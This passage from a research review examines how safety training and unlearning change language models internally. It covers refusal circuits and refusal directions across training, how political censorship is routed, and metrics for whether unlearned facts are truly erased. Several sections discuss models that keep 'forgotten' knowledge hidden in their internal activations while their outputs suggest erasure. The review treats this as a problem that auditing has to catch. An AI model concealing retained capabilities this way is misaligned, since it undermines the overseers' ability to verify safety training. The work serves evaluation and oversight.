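A second problem is that averaging flattens a neuron's activations across tokens. For example, a neuron might be inactive on 19 of 20 tokens and have an activation of 10 on the last one in the base model and 6 in the tuned model. Its tuned average is 0.3. The patch sets the activation to 0.3 at every token, which removes the spike almost completely, whereas DPO only reduced it by 40 per cent. Patching in the base model's own averages would show how much of the effect comes from this flattening.

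Yang and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.99 for all the value vectors, but this doesn't rule out a meaningful change. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity can still differ by 14 per cent of their length. Small changes to the keys could matter too, since each key affects how strongly a neuron responds.

Computing $\sigma(k' \cdot x)$ would isolate each neuron's own change, and patching the weights of large groups of neurons would measure how much those changes lower toxicity. If most of the effect comes from tiny changes in tens of thousands of neurons, this run fits the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis poorly, at least when neurons are the unit of analysis.

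### Refusal circuits at successive checkpoints

Research on refusal has concentrated on circuits. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for refusal circuits in base models and then followed them through safety training. Base models already refuse some harmful requests. On one set of such requests, Llama-3-8B refused 48 per cent, Qwen-2.5-7B 35 per cent and Mistral-7B 16 per cent.

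Yu and colleagues froze the model's weights and gave every row of the MLP matrices an on/off switch, about a million switches in Llama. They trained the switches on 100 harmful prompts to keep on as few rows as possible while still producing refusals, and to prevent refusals when only the other rows were on. Each resulting circuit contained less than 1 per cent of the model and, with the attention layers intact, refused every harmful test prompt.

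That success rate is less conclusive than it sounds. The switches were trained without any harmless prompts, so a circuit that refused everything would also score 100 per cent. Setting a million switches is also a kind of training, and it might produce refusals by combining parts that the intact model uses for something else.

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on one checkpoint, they found different circuits that worked equally well. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of rows they share divided by the number that appear in either, was 0.26. At that overlap, two circuits of 10,000 rows each would share about 4,100 rows, which is far more than expected by chance but less than half of each circuit.

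The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B to refuse by supervised fine-tuning. At each checkpoint they searched for the circuit again, starting from the one they had found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between circuits from neighbouring checkpoints was 0.98 at first and 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. Circuits from several checkpoints into training had an overlap of about 0.60 with the base model's circuit.

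An auditor who searched a base model and its tuned version separately could find circuits with an overlap of only 0.26 even if training had changed nothing. Starting each search from the previous circuit makes the comparison more stable, but the search tends to stay near its starting point, so the overlap could remain high even if the model had come to rely on other components. The overlap could also fall without any change in the model, because the search may move among equally good circuits. Running 20 such searches in a row on one frozen checkpoint would show how much drift the search itself produces.

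A claim about sufficiency, like those He and colleagues certified, is safer. If the switches found on the base model still produce refusals when applied to the tuned model, that set of components is still sufficient, though training may have changed what they compute.

Yu and colleagues also trained only the rows in the base model's circuit and compared this with training an equal number of random rows. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The figures for the trained models are averages over four runs.

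| Model | Before training | Circuit rows trained | Random rows trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 5.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0% | 11.3% | 19.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 5.4% | 12.6% |

Training the circuit reduced harmful answers more than training a random selection of rows. But random rows still achieved between 63 and 79 per cent of the reduction, so training can build refusal in many parts of the network. The comparison was less consistent in single DPO runs. On Qwen, both selections reduced harmful answers to zero, while on Mistral, training random rows hardly reduced them.

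### One skill, three training objectives

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether the training objective affects where refusal takes place. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), a preference method that needs no reference model.

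All three methods made the models safer. On StrongREJECT, a test that includes several kinds of jailbreak, the base Llama model gave harmful answers to 65.5 per cent of prompts. The figure fell to 34.3 per cent with supervised fine-tuning, 6.7 per cent with reasoning and 1.2 per cent with ORPO.

Nguyen and colleagues patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts within each tuned model to locate refusal, using 256 prompt pairs. In the table, positive numbers mark components that promote refusal, and negative numbers mark those that suppress it.

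| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Diffuse, mostly MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Even across components (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Even across components (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in the top layers | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

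Nguyen and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In all three architectures, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. They conclude that training with reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal computation. The consistency across architectures supports this, although the components involved vary a good deal between models.

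The comparison was meant to isolate the training objective, but the training data also differed. Both supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of good and bad responses, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it from the safety data. Anything unusual about the ORPO models could come from that difference in data.

Some of the rankings are also unstable. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rank correlation between component rankings in Gemma was 0.93 for training with reasoning but only 0.45 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 for ORPO. Nearly equal component effects would explain this, since small fluctuations would then reorder them. Even so, knowing which component ranks first in those two models is not very informative. Even two runs of the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint gave different refusal outcomes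 for 18 of the 256 harmless prompts.

These patches also can't show which components training changed. The Llama head that suppresses refusal does so under all three objectives, with effects of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15. It may have behaved that way before any of this training. Repeating the patches in the base model would show whether it did.

### Detecting a request and choosing a response

A tuned model has to recognise that a request is dangerous and then respond accordingly. Several recent studies suggest that post-training mostly changes the second step, which Greg Frank calls routing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Frank used political censorship as a test case because models from different developers respond very differently to the same questions.

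Frank trained probes on nine open models to tell 24 politically sensitive prompts, on topics such as Tiananmen Square, from 24 matched controls. Every probe was 100 per cent accurate, but so were probes that told food from technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because 48 examples are easy to separate in a space of thousands of dimensions. A better test is to train the probe on all topics but one and apply it to the missing topic. Probes on eight models scored between 93.8 and 100 per cent on this test, while probes trained on shuffled labels dropped to chance in ordinary cross-validation.

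The models' answers differed much more in Chinese. Human reviewers judged 94 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be propaganda. GLM-4-9B was accurate 88 per cent of the time, and Phi-4-mini was evasive 59 per cent of the time. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused 18.8 per cent of those asked in Chinese, so its refusals can't be due to missing knowledge alone. Frank also cites Yi-1.5-9B, which recognised sensitive topics but never refused them in English. Yi is a weaker example because it refused 6.2 per cent of the Chinese questions and Frank excluded it from the main results over data quality.

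These comparisons are between models that also differ in pretraining, so they show that similar detection can accompany very different behaviour, but not that post-training created the difference. The routing account also fits some models less well than others. In Qwen3-8B, the direction that marks a topic as sensitive also seems to encode facts about the topic. When Frank intervened on it, the model confused Tiananmen with events such as Pearl Harbor.

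Studies of the same network before and after training provide more direct evidence. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They patched activations between true and false statements to map the positions and layers where factual knowledge affects the answer. In Llama, the maps for the base and instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.98 or higher on seven datasets, though they could still differ at single positions by as much as half the scale. The direction that separates true from false statements was also similar in the base and tuned models, but the refusal direction was not.

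Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed OLMo-3-7B through 25 checkpoints of pretraining and post-training. Three directions that represent moral content settled during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.757 with the base model), and preference and reinforcement training then left them there. The tuned model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor in the base model. The figure would have been about 0.76 if the refusal direction had only rotated along with the moral directions. The precursor is weak but real, since random directions with matching statistics rarely exceeded 0.07.

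Reblitz-Richardson also swapped moral content between 42 matched pairs of requests in the tuned model. The model's moral judgements responded to most of the swapped content, but its refusals responded to little beyond a single direction for harm. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. This result is for one model, and a consistency check on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content.

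### Where the routing happens

In a follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) used 120 pairs of sensitive and ordinary prompts to look for the components that turn detection into refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. The proposed circuit starts with a "gate" head in a middle layer, which triggers later "amplifier" heads that strengthen the signal.

The Qwen gate, a head in layer 17, shows how much a ranking depends on the method. It ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the output. It ranked sixth, on a smaller set of prompts, when Frank weakened a detection direction in each candidate head. It ranked first only when Frank swapped whole activations between sensitive and ordinary prompts, a test that covered ten heads. Disabling the gate reduced the direct contributions of five of the six later heads tested, which supports the proposed order of events.

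The effects are small, however. Swapping in the gate's activation from an ordinary prompt closed 1.1 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, 3.4 per cent in Phi and 8.5 per cent in Gemma. Phi still refused all 30 test prompts with its gate disabled. The study covers only tuned models, so it can't show whether training created the gates or repurposed existing heads.

### Readings that conflict

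Researchers disagree about how much of refusal comes from post-training. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely builds it, whereas Yu and colleagues find working refusal circuits in base models. Both could be right, since a base model that refuses some requests must have some means of doing so, and training could add another that comes to dominate. A direction in the residual stream is also a different object from a set of MLP rows, so the same rows could take part in refusal before and after training but write in a new direction afterward. Du and colleagues found that the tuned model's refusal direction also works in the base model, while the base model's direction has limited effect in the tuned one. The base model's later layers can therefore already respond to a signal that the model rarely produces itself.

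There is also evidence that alignment training reorganises the mechanisms that generate harmful text, as well as adding a gate that changes the routing to them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compares pretrained and aligned models from several families, and finds that aligned models have a clearer separation between the weights behind harmful text and those behind useful abilities. Fully aligned models also produced far fewer harmful responses when explicit refusal played no part. An instruction-tuned Mistral model without dedicated safety training did not show the same pattern.

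In the simplest version of the routing account, early layers detect danger equally well before and after training. If so, the tuned model's late layers should work almost as well on the base model's residual stream as on the tuned model's own. Zhou's four-cell test contradicted this prediction for instruction tuning in general, but its prompts did not single out refusal. Running the same test on harmful requests, with the boundary just above the layers where detection forms, would show whether refusal training left the early layers' contribution unchanged.

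## What unlearning changed

Unlearning is easier to check than other safety training because it has a clear standard of success. An unlearned model should resemble one that was never trained on the forget set (the data to be unlearned), whereas nobody knows what the inside of a correctly refusing network should look like. In an experiment, researchers can train this reference model by fine-tuning a copy of a pretrained network on everything except the forget set. They fine-tune another copy on all the data to get the base model, then run unlearning on it to get the tuned model.

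Most of these experiments use invented facts, which the network can't have learned in pretraining. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions about fictitious authors, and its usual forget set has 400 questions about 20 of them. A tuned model that matches the reference model only in its answers may still store the facts internally.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) turns this comparison into a score from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (erased to the level of the reference model). The method is cross-model activation patching, always into the base model, because that model can still turn a stored fact into an answer.

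Each test item is a question with a known answer, such as the genre an author writes in. The base model reads the question and the correct answer, and the researchers record the log-probability $s_t$ that it gives each of the $T$ answer tokens. In stage 1, they replace its residual stream after layer $\ell$ with the reference model's, at the positions where the model predicts the answer. They then measure the average loss in log-probability:

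$$\Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(s_t - s_t^{\text{ref},\ell}\right).$$

A large loss means the base model's stream at that layer contains information about the answer that the reference model's stream lacks. The score uses only layers where this loss exceeds 0.05.

Stage 2 repeats the procedure with the unlearned model's stream, which gives $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$. If unlearning erased the fact at that layer, this patch should do as much damage as the reference patch. If the fact is intact, the patch should do almost none. The layer erasure ratio is

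$$r_\ell = \frac{\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell}{\Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell},$$

with negative values raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The score for one item is an average of these ratios, weighted by the stage 1 losses:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell\, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\text{ref}}_\ell}.$$

Suppose the reference patch causes losses of 2.0 and 1.0 at two layers, and the unlearned model's patch causes losses of 0.5 and 1.0. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, and the score is $(2.0 \times 0.25 + 1.0 \times 1)/3.0 = 0.5$. Ratios of 0.5 at both layers would give the same score, so an auditor should also look at the ratio at each layer.

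Late layers usually count most because the patch covers only the positions where the model predicts the answer. The base model's upper layers can still attend to the unpatched question and retrieve the fact again. In one published example from a 16-layer model, the stage 1 loss was 0.05 at layer 7 and 1.71 at the last layer.

What a successful patch shows also depends on which model receives it. *TULIP* (2026) points out that if the receiving model has already learned a fact, its later layers may complete the fact themselves, so success doesn't prove that the patched activations carried it. Stage 1 partly corrects for this, because layers where the base model can supply the answer unaided show little loss and get little weight. But the base model might still complete the answer from a faint trace in the unlearned model's residual stream, even if the unlearned model could not.

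### Tests of the score

Lee and colleagues first applied the score to models that had never seen a known share of the forget set.

| Share of forget set not seen | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The setup practically guarantees the results in the top and bottom rows, because at 0 per cent the patch copies the base model's activations back into itself, and at 100 per cent both stages use the same reference model. So the middle rows are the real test, and there the score follows the true share fairly closely.

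The researchers then compared the score with 19 other metrics for faithfulness and robustness, using a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Faithfulness is the probability that a metric correctly ranks a random pair of models, one from 30 trained on the forget set and one from 30 trained without it, so 0.5 is chance. Robustness is how stable the metric is when the researchers compress a model to 4-bit numbers or briefly retrain it on the forget set. They tested robustness on 150 unlearned models, made with eight methods at various settings.

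| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens (applies the base model's output step to earlier layers) | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength (how much of the answer the model can complete) | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio (probability of right against wrong answers) | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| CKA (similarity of representations) | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

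The depth score had the best overall result of the 20 metrics. However, the faithfulness test compares models that openly know the facts with models that never learned them. It includes no models known to hide the facts, which are the models the score is meant to detect. The robustness figures are also not strictly comparable, because Lee and colleagues tested each metric only on the models that metric classified as unlearned.

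The score can vary widely between question types within one model. A model trained to reply "I don't know" averaged 0.624 on 21 yes/no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles. Its overall average was 0.076, so training it to refuse left nearly all the facts in place.

### Why similarity is a poor guide

CKA, or centred kernel alignment, measures whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. It did poorly because unlearning can change a model's representations in ways that have nothing to do with the forgotten facts. If two models represent the same independent features, with variances $\lambda_i$ in one and $\mu_i$ in the other, then

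$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i \mu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \mu_i^2}}.$$

Suppose the base model represents general content with variance 10 and the fact with variance 1, and the reference model represents only the general content. Their CKA similarity is $100/(10\sqrt{101}) \approx 0.995$. If unlearning removes the fact completely but adds an unrelated distortion with variance 5, the unlearned model's similarity to the reference is $100/(10\sqrt{125}) \approx 0.894$, lower than the base model's. Lee and colleagues rescale CKA so that the base model gets 0 and a perfect match gets 1. On that scale, the unlearned model would also get 0, despite having lost the fact.

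The logit lens can also make the opposite mistake and overstate erasure. For one fact in an unlearned model, it gave an erasure score of 0.801, while the depth score was 0.209. Lee and colleagues suggest that unlearning can rotate or distort activations so that a fixed output step can no longer read them correctly, although the base model's remaining layers still can.

### Stored values and how strongly the model uses them

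Other researchers have tried to find out which parts of the network produce the forgetting. In an MLP neuron, unlearning could alter the value vector $v$, the activation $m$ that scales it, or both. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this on Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They used DPO and another common method to make each model forget ten well-known subjects, such as Harry Potter. They then restored parts of the base model in the unlearned one, five consecutive layers at a time, and measured how far the output returned to the base model's:

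$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoring}}{\text{error before restoring}}.$$

The error is the mean squared difference from the base model's logits. A stricter version of the test held the other parts at their unlearned values in the restored layers and all later ones.

| Part restored | Recovery | Recovery in the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 | Very small |
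| Attention outputs | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 (Llama), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Neuron activations in the last layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how strongly the models use their stored values, but not the values themselves. DPO training against toxic text had a similar effect on GPT-2, where toxic neurons kept their weights but became less active.

Restoring the value vectors recovered nothing, which is weak evidence that they are intact. If unlearning had set both $m$ and $v$ to zero, restoring $v$ alone would also recover nothing. Restoring the activations gives stronger evidence. The base model's activations worked well with the unlearned model's value vectors, so those vectors must still write roughly what they used to, at least in the last layers. But the restored activations already reflect whatever the base model retrieved in earlier layers,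 so the experiment doesn't show that the unlearned model's own earlier layers still retrieve the fact.

It also doesn't show which weights changed. The key vectors weren't restored separately, so the neurons' activation could have dropped because those vectors changed or because the neurons' inputs did.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) has evidence that suggests the late layers themselves changed. It compares activations before and after unlearning and finds that they remain very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, then diverge sharply. If the late layers receive almost the same input as before, changes within those layers probably cause most of the divergence. A small early difference could still grow in later layers, though, and Hong and colleagues studied different models.

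Changes in late layers may also affect other topics. Hong and colleagues found that as training made the models worse on the forgotten subjects, their answers to unrelated questions drifted further from their original answers.

### Information that does not reach the output

A model's last hidden state can contain a fact that has no effect on its output. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the final step, in which a matrix $W$ converts the hidden state $R$ into one logit per token. Suppose the fact is encoded as an amount $\mu$ along a direction $v$, which adds $\mu\,Wv$ to the logits. If every entry of $Wv$ is the same, this shifts all logits equally and leaves every probability unchanged.

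More generally, let the entries of $Wv$ differ from some constant by at most $\varepsilon$. Write $S$ for the fact, $Z$ for the output token and $C$ for the text so far. Under some assumptions, including Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$ along $v$, the information about the fact satisfies

$$I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu), \qquad I(S;R) \ge \tfrac12\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu)}{\tau^2}\right),$$

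where $N(\mu)$ is a measure of how widely $\mu$ varies. The upper limit on the output shrinks with $\varepsilon$, but the lower limit on the hidden state doesn't depend on $W$ at all. The theorem shows that a model can hide a fact this way, not that unlearning makes models do so.

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained small decoders on the activations of unlearned models to look for hidden information. In tests on invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, the decoders generally found more of the unlearned material in intermediate layers than appeared in the models' answers. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with sparse autoencoders.

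Reisizadeh and colleagues report no results for the same decoders on a reference model, so it is unclear how much of the material came from the decoders' own training. The TOFU forget set, for example, has 20 questions per author, so unless the researchers split the training and test questions by author, a decoder could have learned about an author in training and used that on the test questions.

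*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) adds this control, along with models in which facts are known to be hidden. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birth cities of invented people, and trained reference models on data that omitted 48 of those people. To hide the facts, Kaleem ran unlearning with the lower layers frozen. This left the residual stream below the trained layers identical to the base model's, so anything the base model had encoded there remained.

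Asking these models questions barely distinguished them from the reference, with separation scores between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Internal tests scored higher, at 0.65 to 1.00. These tests included linear probes, the logit lens and a measure of how readily a model relearns the facts.

However, the internal tests gave conflicting results for ordinary unlearning methods. In Qwen, Kaleem tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), which penalises the forgotten answers, and representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes activations towards a random direction. Probe scores for both were close to the reference, between 0.50 and 0.62. But both relearned the facts more readily than a model that had never known them, with scores of 0.58 to 0.61 for NPO and 0.82 for RMU. So when a linear probe finds nothing, the knowledge may still be present in a form that the probe can't read.

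Unlearning also overshot. A model that never learned where someone was born should not assign the true city an especially low probability, but every unlearned model did. In Qwen, the reference gave the correct city an average log-probability of −11.4. NPO lowered it by another 23 to 46 and RMU by another 8, although some of the drop was general damage that also affected people no model had learned about. The depth score can't detect overshooting because it caps each ratio at 1, a limitation that Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

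### Facts that are hard to unlearn

The same unlearning run can erase one fact and leave another. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look for the reason in the base model's circuits. They use gradients to estimate which connections between components matter for each fact. They then compare that circuit with one from facts that proved easy to unlearn and one from facts that resisted. If the similarities are $s_E$ and $s_H$, the difficulty is

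$$\frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}.$$

A fact with a similarity of 0.6 to the easy circuit and 0.8 to the hard one gets $0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) \approx 0.67$.

To test the metric, they replaced TOFU's usual forget set with sets of easy or hard facts. They measured unlearning efficacy as 100 minus the percentage overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. Averaged over four unlearning methods, efficacy was 57.8 on the usual set, 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set. Unlearning the hard facts also did more damage to the facts the model was supposed to keep.

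Circuits for facts that were easy to unlearn reused a small group of connections, mostly between MLPs in the early and middle layers. Circuits for hard facts were more spread out, ran through deeper layers and had more direct connections to the output. Cheng and colleagues argue that training can easily disrupt a few shared connections, but must coordinate many changes to erase a fact whose circuit is spread out. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), unlearning did less damage to other knowledge in models with less entangled representations when the data and algorithms were held fixed.

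The metric relies on gradient estimates and circuits that may not be unique. The easy and hard reference circuits also depend on the unlearning objective used to find them, although scores based on a different objective correlated at 0.76. Most importantly, the circuits describe the network before unlearning, so they can help predict which facts will be hard to unlearn but can't show what the run changed.

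It is also unclear how these results fit with those of Hong and colleagues. Facts with circuits near the output are not the easiest to suppress, though one might expect them to be if unlearning works mainly by changing activations in the last layers. Running both analyses on the same facts could help explain why.

### From a layer to a changed component

The depth score locates erasure by layer but doesn't identify the component that training changed. In the worked example, the erasure ratio rises from 0.25 at one layer to 1 at the next. Training may have changed the second layer, or an unchanged second layer may have amplified a small difference from earlier layers. Patching the output of a single head or MLP would have the same problem, but weight patching could distinguish between the two explanations.

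Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which they knew which weights stored certain facts. They continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people. The people were divided into six groups, and training on each group could update only a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Investigators can therefore check whether unlearning changes the weights that store a fact. Existing methods targeted those weights very imprecisely, even when the models' answers suggested success. A simple method directed at the correct weights erased the facts well and made them much harder to recover. However, scattering facts over random weights is artificial, so these models are better for testing localisation methods than for learning where ordinary models store facts.

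The reference model seldom exists outside experiments. To create one, a developer who wants to remove dangerous virology from a large model would have to find every relevant text and repeat the pretraining without them. Lee and colleagues show that stage 2 alone, which needs no reference, ranks their 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score does (rank correlation 0.994). This helps in choosing between unlearning methods, but an auditor with only one unlearned model couldn't tell how large a loss would count as complete erasure. The score has also been tested only on TOFU's short factual answers, and dangerous expertise may not break down into facts of that kind.

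Even a reference model can differ from the base model in more than the missing knowledge. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that a model retrained without a tiny share of the data can learn a feature that the original model lacked. In the paper's example, a useful feature predicts the correct label for most of the data and the wrong label for a small group. The group's examples are strong enough to cancel the feature's overall effect, so a network trained on all the data relies on an easier shortcut. A network retrained without the group learns the feature, and its reliance on the shortcut fades.

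They also tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers, and none closely reproduced the retrained models' features. Some stayed close to the original model, while others moved away from it without getting closer to the retrained one. Such differences could add to the depth score's stage 1 loss even though they are unrelated to the forgotten fact. This is probably a small problem on TOFU, where the base and reference models start from the same pretrained network and share most of their fine-tuning data. It could matter more if a developer pretrained a reference model from scratch.
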